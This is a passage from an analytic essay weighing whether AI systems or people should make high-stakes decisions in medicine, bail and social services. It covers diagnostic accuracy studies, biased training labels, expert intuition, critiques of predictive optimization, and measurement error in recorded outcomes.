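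Two other studies tested diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9 percent. Microsoft's "diagnostic orchestrator" could spend up to $8,000 on tests for each of 56 difficult cases. It reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did and spent 19.1 percent less per case. But the physicians in the Microsoft study had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison exaggerates the system's lead over a doctor in an ordinary hospital.

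In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. According to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a system called UpDoc in 2025 to give patients insulin instructions under a more limited arrangement. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to get help.

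*Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a study by Brodeur and colleagues of 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Using nurses' triage notes, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 percent for two attending physicians. The model and the physicians all worked from written notes, so the study did not test whether a system could get the same information from a frightened patient.

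The physician Robert Wachter doubts that AI is ready for that step. He agrees that AI will often do better than doctors when given a curated set of facts. But he points to an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case than when it received a written clinical vignette. In a response that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness, and that one of them turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache".

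Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and could look at the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse. This supports premises 1 and 2 outside simulations, though it supports premise 2 less strongly, because some physicians may not have read the AI's advice, and those who didn't were not overriding it.

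The JAMA article's main evidence for premise 2 is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person to a system that was already better than people made the results worse on average. For premise 3, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. But Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has a good measure of how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong. Without one, it is hard to say how many patients a better system would spare from a wrong diagnosis.

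Two of the authors could make money from the change they recommend. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, which makes o3. The Medical Republic, in *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare companies. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, readers have reason to check which studies the authors emphasised. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that many of the studies were simulations and that some do not support the thesis, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The authors acknowledge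 that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including one on an intermittent heart rhythm disorder.

### Better steps and better outcomes

The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), disputes that these results mean better care. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve quality by measuring what they do, such as whether doctors follow a guideline. Ranji says they learned that a better score on these measures does not always mean that patients do better. Some measures track outcomes closely, while others spread through medicine with little evidence behind them.

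He cites a 2026 randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. A language model that advised clinicians improved how they documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not affect treatment failure, the trial's main outcome.

Ranji's objection applies to premise 3. Even if AI is more accurate at a step such as diagnosis, a patient gains nothing when the right diagnosis leads to the same treatment, or when the patient cannot afford the treatment. Most of the studies above measure only the diagnosis or recommendation. The insulin trial goes further, but reaching the best dose sooner is only a step towards better health.

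The Kenyan trial is weaker evidence against the JAMA article than it appears, because it tested an advisory system. Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that the system might have done better without the clinicians. To find out, researchers would have to compare AI alone with ordinary care and track the patients' outcomes. Emanuel agrees that researchers need more real-world tests, and says that regulatory, liability and payment rules are hindering them.

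### Whether biased rules are easier to correct

Supporters also argue that giving the decision back to people does not remove the influence of the history recorded in contested training data. A judge's experience comes from the same courts that produced the records, and a manager's idea of a good employee comes partly from the people the firm used to hire. When a system applies a rule, other people can at least examine that rule for bias.

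Kleinberg and colleagues develop this argument for discrimination law. They admit that nobody can predict what a complex model will do just by reading its code. But an investigator can run it, change one fact about an applicant and run it again. The same test is impossible with a judge, because nobody can change only the defendant's race or erase the judge's memory of the first hearing. People may also lie about their reasons or not know them.

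With a model, the investigator can also look for the source of a gap between groups. The gap might come from the outcome the developers chose to predict, the facts they gave the model, the way they trained it, or something outside the decision, such as worse schools. Correcting a shared rule changes every later case, though an undetected error also affects them all. Investigators can trace the source only if developers keep the data and records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

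Slobogin gives a more specific answer for bail. He accepts that police may arrest Black people more often than white people for drug possession even when the two groups use drugs at similar rates. He says the PSA reduces this problem because its criminal history items count convictions, not arrests. This addresses some of the score's inputs, but the outcome the PSA predicts is still a new arrest.

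An example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows how a correction can work and what it assumes. Suppose a college predicts applicants' grades partly from teachers' letters, and teachers write weaker letters than students of one racial group deserve. A model given applicants' race can learn that these students later get better grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions.

In a hypothetical example, students in two groups of equal size have equally good letters, but their average college grades are 3.0 in group A and 3.4 in group B. A model that isn't given the group predicts 3.2 for everyone. A model that is given the group predicts 3.4 for group B, which removes the effect of the teachers' bias. But if professors also mark group B down by 0.4, both groups have average recorded grades of 3.0, and the model predicts 3.0 for both. If an investigator then changes an applicant's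 group and runs the model again, the prediction stays the same, even though group B's work deserves higher grades than it received.

The model could correct for the letters because everyone trusted the grades. To correct for the grades, someone has to decide that they are wrong and by how much. When informed people disagree about that, they also disagree about what a corrected model would predict. This is an objection to premise 1, since someone who rejects arrests as a measure of crime will not accept a tool's success at predicting arrests as a reason to let it decide who goes to jail.

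Kleinberg and colleagues partly concede the point. They claim that a model removes human bias only "conditional on getting objectives and data right". If a college's aims conflict, they say, the model can show how much of one aim the college must give up for the other, but people still have to choose. In a related paper, *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018), they argue that fairness concerns should change how people use a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction itself. That advice also assumes people have agreed on what to predict.

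A supporter can reply that judges and managers also need a standard and usually leave it unstated, while a written label at least gives people something definite to argue about. Refusing to use any biased data may also be impractical. Kleinberg and colleagues ask how a mortgage lender could judge risk without knowing a borrower's income, assets or repayment history. These are good reasons not to assume a person would decide better, but they don't show that the system predicts the right thing. The argument for letting it decide is therefore much stronger for insulin than for bail, because doctors and patients largely agree on what a good dose should achieve.

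## The case for leaving the decision to a person

People who would leave the decision to a judge, doctor or caseworker argue that decisions have aims besides the predicted outcome, that institutions owe people individual consideration and reasons they can respond to, and that someone must be accountable for the result. These arguments could hold even if the system made fewer errors. Some also argue that an experienced person can see things the system cannot, but not all claim that humans predict better than statistical rules.

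### When experienced people see more

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and found a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A system trained on hospital records could not have used signs that nobody had written down.

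In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examine when expert intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, and Klein had studied how well it serves people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A fire commander judging whether a building will collapse can meet both conditions, but a stock trader cannot meet the first, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it.

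An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for reliable judgment hold. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

Courts and personnel offices do badly by this standard. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise in chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance in court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and psychiatrists. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks but not others.

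One likely reason is poor feedback. A bail judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician thought he could sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. A judge could make a milder version of this mistake. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites research showing that pretrial detention leads to more trouble with the law later. A judge who sees a former detainee arrested again may take the arrest as proof of good judgement when the detention was partly to blame.

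Kahneman and Klein list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the things an algorithm needs. Contested training data does not provide one, which counts against letting the system decide. But a person also needs a trustworthy outcome to learn from experience, and a judge who learns from arrests will learn the wrong lessons if arrests are a bad measure of crime.

### When the best prediction is not the best decision

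The argument from omitted payoffs is easiest to see in child welfare. In the constructed example below, a system correctly estimates the chance that each of two children will suffer serious harm at home. Serious harm counts as 100 points. Taking a child away also does harm. Child A is a baby whose grandmother lives next door and can take her in. Child B is ten and, if taken away, would lose his school and his two younger brothers.

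| | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm at home | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of serious harm after removal | 5% | 5% |
| Harm from the separation itself | 10 | 40 |
| Expected harm if the child stays | 30 | 40 |
| Expected harm if the agency removes the child | 15 | 45 |

Removal is better when

(risk at home − risk after removal) × 100 > harm from the separation.

That is true for A, since 25 is more than 10, but not for B, since 35 is less than 40. So the agency should remove A and leave B at home, even though B is at higher risk. No single cut-off on the risk score can produce both decisions, because any cut-off low enough to include A also includes B.

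The law requires bail judges to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions that will do so. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023. A judge he calls Garcia described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing about 0.1 gram of crack. His long record gave him a high risk score, and the pretrial office recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring if she released him. Garcia rejected the recommendation. She thought the score overstated his risk, but even if she had accepted it, she could have decided that a likely arrest for another tiny amount of crack did not justify such restrictions.

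An agency could respond by adding the omitted aims to the rule. For instance, it could record whether a child has a relative nearby and set a higher threshold for children who would be separated from their siblings. This works if officials can agree on the aims in advance and record the relevant facts. In that case, the example shows that people should choose the aims, but not that a person must decide each case.

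Letting individuals decide also has a drawback, because they weigh things differently. Many of the judges Esthappan interviewed used their own moral views of particular charges to decide when to trust a score. They also saw their job differently. Judge Jones wondered whether a defendant needed punishment or help, while Judge Davis said it was not her role to be a "social engineer". A homeless defendant might do better or worse depending on which of them was sitting that day. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, since the judges did not all decide the same cases.

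### What doctors add to a diagnosis

In medicine, the omitted aims are often the patient's, as the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in a commentary quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases. But they say that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because many patients have several illnesses at once, live in difficult circumstances or want something other than what the clinical trials measured. Rajiva Gupta, a physician writing in the Hindustan Times, adds that a diagnosis does not establish whether the patient wants the treatment, or can afford or tolerate it.

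Usually, though, the patient knows these things best. A doctor has to ask about them, and a system could too. The argument is therefore a good reason to give the patient the last word, but a weaker reason to give it to the doctor.

Wachter concedes even more to the JAMA article by Emanuel and his co-authors. He expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture of a messy real case, which many doctors had assumed would remain a human skill. But he objects that the article leaves out the many other things physicians do for patients, which he thinks patients will continue to value. He compares physicians to doormen, who do more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas physicians make many deadly mistakes. They cite studies in which 15 to 35 percent of older people living at home were taking drugs that the American Geriatrics Society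 considers inappropriate for their age.

The relationship between doctor and patient may also be easier for AI to imitate than doctors hope. Wachter told KevinMD (2026) that AI is the first technology he has seen that feels like talking with a human. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) cites a review in which patients found chatbots more empathetic than clinicians in 13 of 15 studies. The studies covered only written conversations, so they leave out the physical examination and the doctor who sits with a frightened family.

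Topol still wants physicians to supervise AI, and he has good evidence that a physician with AI can do better than a physician alone. In a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found about 30 percent more breast cancers than those who did not. But the trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

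### Consideration of a person's own case

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical rule fails to do this, however accurate it is, because it predicts what one person will do from what other people did. Geddes argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms in courts get their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

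A hypothetical defendant missed two hearings because her child was in hospital. The hospital stays matter even if they don't change the forecast, because she was not at fault. This differs from Meehl's broken-leg example, where a special fact matters because it changes the forecast. If a judge tells her he is setting bail because she missed the hearings, she can show him the hospital's letters. A points table can also list the missed hearings, and she can check that the list is right, but the table has no step for judging whether her excuse is good enough.

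Human judgement does not automatically meet this ideal either. Kahneman and Klein endorse Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On that view, a judge who senses that a defendant will flee is matching him to defendants she remembers, so she is also generalising from earlier cases.

Setting the resemblance aside takes deliberate thought, which takes time. In the courts Esthappan studied, hearings lasted between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, most often about five. One judge said she received the reports as the case was being called. Another said that when he was in a hurry, he went straight to the score.

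The reasons a judge gives for a decision may not be her real ones. Many of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was politically awkward, judges said they had decided "despite" it. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that the victim opposed. Even honest experts may not know their reasons. The neonatal nurses, who are the best example of people with private information, were right about the babies but could not explain their judgments.

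A stated reason is useful even when it is not the real one. The defendant can dispute it, and a higher court can reject it as too weak to support the decision. But this helps people equally only if judges give everyone's reasons the same attention. Binns recognises that uneven use of human judgement can itself be unfair.

### Someone to answer for the result

Parsons and Rodman call accountability the clinician's "enduring role". They argue that a doctor who will have to answer for a decision weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choice would preserve the relationship if things went badly. According to UVA Research News, they add that this accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome.

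The American Medical Association takes a similar position. Its August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians. One is clinical judgement, which means physicians remain responsible for balancing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. The association does not want to preserve every task physicians now perform, and it expects them to help decide which tasks patients, other staff or technology can safely take on. Its chief executive, John Whyte, was less flexible in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, saying physicians "have to be in the loop".

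The framework is a statement of principles and contains no evidence that patients do better when a physician decides. The association also represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome, as the Khoslas do on the other side.

Holding a person answerable for a decision can be unfair to that person. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes Wachter on a question from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, about a physician who has learned to trust an AI after it was right the last 20 times. The AI then makes a mistake, and the patient sues the physician. By Parsons and Rodman's condition, a physician who had stopped thinking about the cases did not really own the decision, but would still be blamed for it.

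Accountability can also make decisions worse. The judges Esthappan studied feared releasing someone who then hurt a victim, which one called "your worst nightmare". They faced no similar scrutiny for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. In two of the four counties, they also had to win re-election. These pressures give judges a reason to detain people that is unrelated to the risk they pose. Some judges also used the score to shift responsibility to the tool, which fits Albright's explanation of why Kentucky judges followed lenient recommendations.

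Someone can also be answerable without a person deciding each case. A hospital or court could accept responsibility for every decision its system makes, and compensate people when the system is wrong. This would not replace the attention of a doctor who expects to see the patient again, but an injured patient could still hold the hospital to account.

### Whether a person can doubt the data

Supporters of human judgement can also argue that contested data strengthens their case, because a person can question the labels that a model is trained to reproduce.

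Suppose that half of the released defendants in each of two equally large districts commit another crime. Police catch 60 percent of these offenders in the first district and 30 percent in the second, and never arrest an innocent person. Then 30 percent of released defendants in the first district and 15 percent in the second are arrested again, and a model trained on arrests will learn to predict those figures. If it predicted 50 percent in both districts, it would be right about crime, but its average Brier penalty (the squared error of its predictions, here measured against arrests) would rise from about 0.17 to 0.25, and its developers would conclude that it had got worse. A judge who knew that the police caught a smaller share of offenders in the second district could treat the two groups alike.

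Some judges question the facts that go into a score. Many of those Esthappan interviewed distrusted high scores that came from old criminal records, which they saw as possible stand-ins for race and poverty. Judge Williams wondered whether her court's tool gave too much weight to unemployment and to not finishing school. These doubts were not about using arrests as the outcome.

A judge who also wanted to correct the label would need to know roughly how many offenders the police miss in each district, which a court file does not contain. Someone who doubts the data without knowing which way it is wrong may make the error larger. The judge's other information may have much of the same bias if it also comes from the police. The judges Esthappan studied had only the police's account of the arrest until the hearing began, and judges in three of the four counties said that a shortage of public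 defenders often left defendants without a lawyer.

A person can add more to a decision when they have evidence from outside the disputed record. A caseworker who visits a family several times can compare the agency's file with what she sees in the home. A bail judge with five minutes and a police report has little to compare with the AI system's risk score, so contested data is a stronger reason to leave the decision to a person in the first case than in the second.

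## The case against deciding by prediction

A third group argues that when informed people dispute a system's training data, its predictions should not be used either to make decisions or to advise the people making them. A risk score forecasts the same disputed outcome whether a judge considers it or a court follows it automatically.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make this case in the most detail in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. A college does this if it picks applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a published test score. They think their criticism applies more strongly the closer a system comes to this definition, and so less strongly when a person treats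 the prediction as one factor among several.

Wang and colleagues found 47 examples of predictive systems and studied eight, which inform decisions about bail, child protection, hiring, student support, lending, suicide prevention, health care and life insurance. They raise seven objections to developers' common claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient.

### Seven objections

A correct prediction may not show what to do. Colleges use tools such as EAB's Navigate to find students who are likely to drop out and offer them help. One student may be failing her courses while another plans to move to a different city. Both could have the same risk score, but tutoring would help only the first.

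Developers also often have to predict a proxy for the outcome they care about. Optum's ImpactPro, for example, selects patients for an extra-care programme meant for the sickest, but it predicts how much patients will cost.

A system may be used on a population unlike the one in its training data. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as it was in that data, so the tool's risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Wang and colleagues say that technical changes cannot remove any of their objections, but Slobogin's requirement of local data would largely answer this one.

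Wang and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals. They report that Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while a 2021 study found 0.63. This example is weak because sepsis is a disease rather than a social outcome, and a tool that does badly in new hospitals may only need better data.

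The fifth objection is that errors can fall unequally on different groups. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) recounts a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica that the false positive rate of COMPAS was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. A calibrated tool cannot avoid such a gap when the groups have different arrest rates. In a constructed example with two groups of 100 people, 60 percent of those a tool flags in each group are arrested again, as are 20 percent of those it doesn't flag.

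| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| People with a new arrest | 40 | 28 |
| People flagged who had no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| All people with no new arrest | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The developer could equalise the false positive rates, but a flag would then mean a different level of risk in each group. Anyone who thinks the difference in arrests comes from policing will also deny that the original flag meant the same level of risk in both groups.

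People also need a way to challenge mistakes. In 2013 the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. It led to wrongful accusations against 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data that they had no way to correct. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. An agency can explain its decisions and hear appeals, but paying staff to do so reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

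Finally, people may change their behaviour to get a better score. The proposed LYFT score would have allocated donated kidneys partly by how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, so people would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. Probably few people would risk kidney failure for a better place in the queue. COMPAS is a more convincing example, because its questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal," and most can guess that it is safer to disagree.

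Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection. Partial evidence includes findings about similar systems and the team's own analysis. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, they have only partial evidence on all seven objections. They say this is partly because companies disclose so little. They want developers to have to show that a system avoids these problems before anyone uses it. They would require little of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday, but much more of a court, because a defendant cannot take his case elsewhere.

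### Finding out what helps

Some critics would keep the data but use it for a different purpose. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that the main ethical question about risk tools in criminal justice is what they are for. A judge can use a score built on fixed facts such as past convictions to decide whom not to release, but the score gives little idea of how to lower anyone's risk. The paper proposes using machine learning to find factors correlated with reoffending, then running experiments to learn which of them cause it.

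Barabas and colleagues give an example of how a prediction can mislead. Heavy policing in a neighbourhood may cause both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, so a court might send resentful people to therapy. The arrests would continue as long as the heavy policing did. A randomised trial could show that the therapy doesn't reduce arrests. They also cite a trial in Philadelphia in which light supervision reduced new crime among low-risk offenders more than intensive supervision did.

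An experiment still needs an outcome to measure. If researchers count arrests, they use the same disputed label as the risk tool, and officers may catch more of the people they watch most closely.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, express the difference between risk and benefit mathematically. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome without help, Y(1) the outcome with help, and X the recorded facts about that person. A risk tool selects the people with the worst expected Y(0). To do the most good with a limited number of places, an agency should instead select the people with the largest expected benefit, which is

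E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

Suppose that tutoring lowers the chance of dropping out from 80 to 75 percent for one group of students and from 50 to 20 percent for another. A college with 100 tutoring places would prevent 5 students from dropping out by giving the places to the first group, and 30 by giving them to the second.

An American scheme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment services. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2003 study found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. They also cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect. However, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University.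 The advising may have contributed more to that increase than the data did.

Prediction may be enough when help works for nearly everyone who needs it. Liu and colleagues give the example of Los Angeles County, where researchers predicted who would become homeless so that outreach workers could offer them money. If a large payment almost always prevents homelessness, the county only needs to know who is at risk.

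Choosing people by expected benefit has its own difficulties. Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. An agency may also have good moral reasons to put the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. And since an estimate of benefit is also a prediction from recorded outcomes, Liu and colleagues give agencies a reason to predict something more useful but not to stop predicting.

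### The limits of predicting life outcomes

The claim that social outcomes are hard to predict has much better support than the sepsis example. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, hundreds of researchers used survey data on American children from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes for them and their families at age 15. The best entries did only modestly better than a linear formula with four variables.

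Later results are similar. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. The results so far come from half the sample (2,121 families). They also come from well-established methods, so newer methods might do better.

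More data did not solve the problem in the Netherlands. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models used a survey of 1,382 people and others used government registers covering about 6 million. The organisers compared them by their F1 score,

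F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of predicted births that happened and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best survey model had a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 66 percent, which gives 0.76. The best register model scored 0.59, and a language model and a transformer trained on life histories each scored 0.57. People's own stated plans to have children were enough to score 0.64.

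Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy. Even a model given every other relevant factor in the simulation would have scored only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. The best real model scored well below that, so some of its errors probably came from missing information or imperfect methods. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for such missing information by interviewing 40 families from a long-running study. Liu and colleagues report that the interviews showed how much depended on things the surveys had not measured.

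Richer records can improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) describes predictions made from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Like the parole transcripts, the essays contained useful information that a list of variables could leave out.

The fact that an outcome is hard to predict does not mean caseworkers predict it better than models do. But if a four-variable formula does nearly as well as the best model, an agency loses little accuracy by choosing a rule short enough for applicants to check.

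### Other ways to allocate

The most direct alternative to ranking applicants is to provide enough places for everyone who is eligible. An agency that cannot afford this can still ask whether the money for a model would do more good if spent on extra places. Suppose it can fund 100 places and 30 percent of applicants would benefit from one. A lottery would help 30 people. If a model raised the share of recipients who benefit to 40 percent and cost as much as 10 places, the agency could help 36 people. If the model cost as much as 30 places, the agency could help only 28. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Perdomo in which adding places usually did more good than better targeting when resources were very scarce.

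Where places remain scarce, as with college places or research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Using a lottery makes clear that nobody can reliably rank the qualified applicants. It also lets researchers compare winners with losers to see how much a place helped. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit bail, where equal treatment matters more.

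Another option is to publish simple criteria. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers. People could tell when their turn would come and argue about who should go first. Officials could also reward health workers for the risks they had taken, which a ranking by risk of death would have ignored. But the states used age partly because it predicted death from Covid-19, so they were still deciding partly by prediction, in a form that the public could understand. Simple criteria can also be crude, and a well-organised group may lobby to be added to the list. Narayanan now recommends combining published categories with predictive models.

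An agency can also change how it treats people. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by HRDAG, a group of data scientists who work on human rights, points out that a score does not help a defendant whose problem is homelessness or drug use. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed hearings. A family whose child has a high risk score because of poverty may need money more than an investigation.

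Some critics think no bail prediction is good enough to justify jail. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

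### What the critics still have to show

Supporters of prediction reply that somebody still has to choose. After 2013, many American cities used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people should get scarce housing. Its developer later announced that cities should phase it out, after evaluations found problems, including worse outcomes for some groups. But dropping the questionnaire did not create more housing. Liu and colleagues note that the alternatives can include first come, first served, luck, and caseworkers who use their discretion unevenly.

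Several of the seven objections also apply to the people who now make these decisions. A judge cannot see unreported crime, may misjudge a defendant who has rehearsed his answers, and can be hard to challenge. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with such judges in the New York estimate. Besides the possible fall in jailing, they estimated that a model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. A list of the model's faults does not show that judges do better, so a critic has to dispute the comparison or offer a better alternative.

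Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative has the same faults or causes other serious harm. So critics also need evidence that their alternative does better on a measure both sides accept. The vaccine example doesn't provide it, because Wang and colleagues don't compare the number of deaths with the number expected under another policy. Narayanan cites a study arguing that vaccinating the most socially active people first could have saved far more lives than starting with the oldest.

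For bail, missed hearings would be a good outcome to test first, because courts record directly whether a released defendant appears. A court could randomly assign some defendants to release with reminders and others to its usual process with a risk score, then compare missed hearings and days in jail. The trial could show whether reminders deal with missed hearings better than the usual process does, but it would not settle the dispute over new crime.

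## When the recorded outcome is not the one that matters

As the example of the two police districts showed, a forecast that corrects for gaps in the arrest records looks worse when developers score it against arrests. Developers also can't tell from that score whether the correction was good.

In a constructed example, 20 percent of the released defendants in each of two equally large groups commit another crime. Police catch half of these offenders in group A and a quarter in group B, and never arrest an innocent person. They arrest 10 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B, so a model calibrated to arrests gives people in group A twice the score of people in group B. One reviewer knows how often the police catch offenders in each group and estimates everyone's risk of committing another crime at 20 percent. Another reviewer mixes up the two detection rates, so she estimates 40 percent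 for group A and 10 percent for group B. The last two columns give the average Brier penalty, where lower is better.

| | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B | Penalty against arrests | Penalty against crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 5% | 0.069 | 0.176 |
| Reviewer with the right detection rates | 20% | 20% | 0.085 | 0.160 |
| Reviewer with the rates reversed | 40% | 10% | 0.115 | 0.185 |

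The first reviewer is the most accurate of the three when judged by crimes, and the second is the least accurate. But a real court can calculate the penalty only against arrests, and by that measure both reviewers look worse than the model. The model's AUC is misleading too, because it is 0.59 for arrests but 0.5 for crimes, so all of the model's apparent skill comes from differences in policing. The example favours neither the system nor the person, because a court has no way to tell the first reviewer from the second.

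### Five ways a target can go wrong

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general framework for this problem. It distinguishes Y*, the outcome the decision-maker cares about, from Y, the recorded outcome the model predicts in its place, and identifies five sources of error. The differences between them can be illustrated with a hypothetical hospital that runs a care programme for patients likely to become seriously ill and wants to train a model on its past records to choose them.

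Outcome measurement error arises because the hospital's files record each patient's bills, which are only a rough proxy for how ill the patient was. Intervention effects arise if the programme works. Patients who joined it stayed well, so the model learns that people like them are at low risk and stops recommending them for it. Selective labels mean that the hospital has no record of how enrolled patients would have done without the programme. Selection bias arises if doctors enrolled some kinds of patient far more often than others, because the records of unenrolled patients then include few of them. Confounding arises if doctors chose patients for a reason missing from the files, such as looking frail, that also affected how ill they became. Enrolled patients could then do worse than others with identical files even if the programme helped them.

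Four of these five errors occur only when the decision can change the outcome. The fifth, measurement error, can occur anywhere, even when people label online comments and no decision depends on the answer.

Guerdan and colleagues also separate two steps in building a model. Developers first adopt a measurement model, an assumption about how the records relate to Y*. Then they fit a prediction model to the resulting labels. Developers who use arrests as labels without adjustment are assuming that Y* = Y, whether or not they realise it. They can test the prediction step on cases held back from training, but those cases also contain only Y, so a good result is no evidence that the measurement step was right.

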